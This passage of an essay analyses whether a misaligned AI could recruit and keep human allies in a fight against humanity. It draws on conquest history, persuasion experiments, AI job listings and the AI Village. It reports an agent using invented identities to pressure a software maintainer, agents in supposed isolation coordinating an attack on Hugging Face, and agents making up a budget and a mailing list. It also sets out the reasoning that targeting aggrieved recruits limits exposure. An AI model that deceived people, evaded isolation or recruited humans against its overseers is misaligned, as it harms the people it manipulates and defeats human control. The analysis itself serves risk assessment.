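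All these estimates also depend on whether an AI that could win would choose to fight. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, acquisitive AI that is stronger than humans and chooses whether to trade with them or steal from them, and it concludes that catastrophe isn't inevitable even then. In an exchange about Dung's paper, one participant pointed out that war usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would, and doubted that a war involving AIs would divide cleanly into humans and machines. Another replied that the two sides might disagree about who would win. If the AI's side puts its chances at 99 percent and the humans put their own at 50, their demands add up to 149 percent of what there is to divide, and no settlement can satisfy both unless war would be extremely destructive. Humans would also need some reason to trust the AI to keep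 its promises once it had grown stronger, and the Tlaxcalans had cause to worry about the same thing with Spain.

Counting only the core force would make that kind of mistake more likely. A government might see one AI with a small share of the world's computers, feel sure of victory and refuse a compromise, without counting the companies, officials or other AIs that would side with that AI or stay out of the fight.

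## Whether AI systems can recruit and coordinate people

An advantage in recruiting has several parts, and an AI could have some without the others. A recruiter has to find people with a reason to join, make them an offer they believe, get them to act together and keep them when the war goes badly. Cortés heard about Tlaxcala's quarrel with the Aztecs from other locals, Clive promised Mir Jafar a throne, and the East India Company drilled and paid its sepoys. Sousa brought more than 15,000 lascarins into Kandy but could not keep them. Most experiments so far measure the ability to change a stranger's mind in conversation, a more general skill that would help with all of these tasks.

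### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading commercial AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the table gives each group's effect relative to that control.

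| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After further coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, 43 of them still trailed it by 4.1 points. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

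The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner who made many false claims.

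That is a large advantage in a text chat between strangers, but it may not carry over to other settings. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI might not outdo persuaders whom people already know and trust. Tlaxcala's council, for example, knew Maxixcatl, who argued for the alliance with Cortés. An older model, Llama 3.1, did less well against experienced debaters. In *This House Debates AI*, it won 51.2 percent of 100 written debates against 20 of them. The raters judged who had debated better, which is different from changing someone's opinion.

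The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Slightly more people gave something after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, but most of the difference came from donors giving more.

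### From a donation to dangerous service

Participants in the experiments risked nothing by giving away part of a bonus they had received minutes earlier. A Tlaxcalan who marched with Cortés could lose his life, and his city could be destroyed if the Spaniards lost. He also had to decide again whether to keep fighting each time the campaign went wrong, while the Aztecs made offers of their own, whereas nobody argued the other side in the experiments. The decision to join a war also depends on how many others are expected to join, as in the example of the four cities, so experiments that use private chats with one person leave out much of the problem.

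Two other experiments came a little closer to political recruitment. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Signing required a name and an email address. The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

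The effect was much weaker when the action took effort. Participants could raise more money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked to the AI clicked only 2.3 times more on average. That difference was no longer statistically significant when the child-poverty petition was excluded. Clicking is tedious but safe, so the result is a poor guide to how people would respond to danger, but it suggests that the large effect on signatures may not extend to more demanding forms of help.

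How much a version of the AI changed opinions was only weakly correlated with how many signatures it collected (0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second). With so few versions, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the AI's lead over champion debaters in changing opinions is weak evidence that it would also lead in getting people to act.

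### Finding the people who would join

In the petition experiments, the AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but the additional signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Cortés and Clive likewise gained allies through grievances they did not have to create. An AI looking for recruits would probably do better to search for people who already wanted what it was offering than to try to convert everyone else.

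The experiments did not test that search, because the researchers recruited and paid the participants and assigned each one a petition at random. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that, outside a paid survey, getting people to engage with an AI at all may be a bigger obstacle than choosing the right arguments.

Selection matters even more if the plan has to stay secret. Suppose an AI asks a million people to join an illegal and dangerous plan. If one in 1,000 agrees and one in 100 reports the approach, the AI gains 1,000 recruits but the authorities receive 10,000 warnings. If the AI could instead identify 2,000 people of whom half would agree, the same reporting rate would produce 20 warnings for the same 1,000 recruits. Being able to talk to millions of people at once is therefore much less useful for a conspiracy than for an election campaign, unless the AI also knows whom to approach.

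In July 2026, an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, chose whom to approach based on their useful position rather than any grievance. This happened during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and supported the persuasion experiments. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent researched the maintainers of a public software project and used invented identities to pressure one of them to accept a harmful change, but the maintainer refused.

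The agent had not been told to deceive anyone. AISI found unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had allowed internet access with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, and it could not tell when the agent understood that its actions were real. The incident shows that an agent may try to get human help by deception. It also shows one person withholding that help, which can stop an AI that needs human cooperation. But AISI thought several attempts had failed only narrowly, because someone had been careful.

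### Offers and wages

The simplest offer an AI can make is a wage. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs for people and holds the payment until the work is done. A worker who trusts the website could therefore believe an AI's offer without knowing anything about the AI.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too, so an AI did not necessarily decide to offer those jobs. The listings had room for 12,049 workers at a median price of $25 each and attracted 50,953 applications.

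Only 295 places seem to have been filled, about 2.4 percent. (The paper once calls these 295 listings, but its breakdown makes sense only if they are places.) That is about 173 applications for every filled place. People were clearly willing to apply for small jobs on a site that advertised AI employers, though some were probably just curious. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a listing and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. A reporter apparently earned nothing either, judging by the headline of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), which includes the words "didn't make a single cent".

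By 31 May there were still few identifiable AI employers. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) found 779 listings for actual tasks, nearly all on RentAHuman. Accounts labelled as human posted 676 of them, and accounts labelled as agents or bots posted 72, under only 20 account names. The labels are unverified. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings.

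Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* gives a much larger figure, more than 11,000 job ads. This may be a count of places rather than ads, since the website's total of 12,049 "bounties" in February matched the number of places in Mehta and Deshkumar's 303 listings. Semafor also describes an agent helping to run a convention that paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low. The agent noticed a need and hired a person to meet it, but the job was harmless and took one trip.

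Doing a paid errand is only slightly like serving as a mercenary, and even less like being an ally. The Company's sepoys stayed for years and fought. Mir Jafar took a risk for a reward that Clive could deliver only if they won. An AI could recruit allies this way only if people believed that it could win and that it would keep its promise once it no longer needed them. Neither the listings nor the persuasion experiments tested whether people would believe this.

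### Directing people

In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the website AI Digest, a few AI agents share a group chat and work on long projects, each using its own computer. In 2025, four of them set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that 23 people came to the event in a San Francisco park on 18 June.

The four agents produced the story, slides and sign-up form and publicised the event on Twitter, where one of them found a volunteer host, Larissa Schiavo. But they sent only eight emails to venues in 26 days. One agent made up a budget and later a mailing list of 93 people. All four spent four days looking for the list, continuing even after humans told them it did not exist. The organisers eventually told them to give up on a venue and choose a park, and supplied someone to stream the event.

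Schiavo's initiative helped hold the event together. Schiavo (2025) recounts in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she asked the agents for instructions, received no confirmation, and decided to go anyway, bringing her own internet connection. The slides reached her 22 minutes before the event was due to start. Cortés also had allies who acted without waiting for him, but he had to keep rival cities working together while people were dying. The guests in the park had come for an enjoyable evening and had no quarrels for the agents to settle.

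These were 2025 models. Much more capable ones have since appeared, but greater capability did not automatically make agents better at enlisting people. The Village's agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025, and AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that newer agents raised less the following year. The newer agents had just spent a week interacting with AI agents outside the Village, and they directed most of their appeals to other AIs, which presumably had little money to donate. The comparison is not a controlled test, since the novelty of donating at an AI's request may also have worn off.

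The Village had modest success with park clean-ups. According to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, 13 people signed up, and one outsider cleaned a park in Philadelphia after reading the agents' articles, then organised a group of her own. That summary is AI-written, and the page warns that it may contain mistakes. If it is accurate, the agents gained a helper who recruited others, which is how a small core force can grow without persuading everyone itself. But many people already approve of cleaning parks, and nobody was trying to stop the clean-ups.

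AI agents have coordinated with one another on a far larger scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026, and that about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Such coordination enlarges the core force, but is not evidence that the agents could recruit humans.

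A core force that coordinates well might also direct human recruits well. Taxi and delivery companies already use software to assign work to large numbers of people. But the drivers know that a company is responsible for the instructions, and they can complain to it or sue it. An AI acting against its developers would have to use such an organisation's authority or get people to follow it without one. The Village's volunteers followed AI agents, but the project's human organisers were publicly known and could step in.

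### Keeping people

The persuasive effects faded over the following months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments responded, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the AI or the canvassers on how much participants gave.

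Nearly two years passed between Tlaxcala's alliance with Cortés and the fall of Tenochtitlan, so an influence that faded this fast would have been little use to him by the end. But Cortés dealt with the Tlaxcalans repeatedly, and an AI could speak to the same person every day. The researchers did not test whether repeated conversations would preserve or strengthen the effect. They also measured opinions about policy, not attachment to the AI.

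Some people become attached to a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company restored the older model for paying subscribers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. The protests show that users will pressure a developer to keep a model they like. They are much weaker evidence that a model could get users to act at its request, because these users were defending a service they wanted to keep, and protesting online required little of them.

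Most of Sousa's last lascarins deserted him even though they were paid promptly. None of the experiments or cases described here tested the loyalty of an AI's human helpers as hard, with helpers who had something to lose, a rival trying to recruit them and good reason to think the AI was failing. The RentAHuman listings record offers of work, not whether anyone stayed with an employer, and the Village's volunteers could leave without losing anything.

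Lasting loyalty would matter less if an AI only needed people to stay out of its way. Neutrals also lower the margin in the recruitment formula. Mir Jafar had to hold his troops back for only a few hours, and an effect that disappears within months could easily last that long. But the experiments all tested whether people could be persuaded to agree, sign or give, and none tested whether an AI could talk someone out of a duty he would otherwise have carried out.
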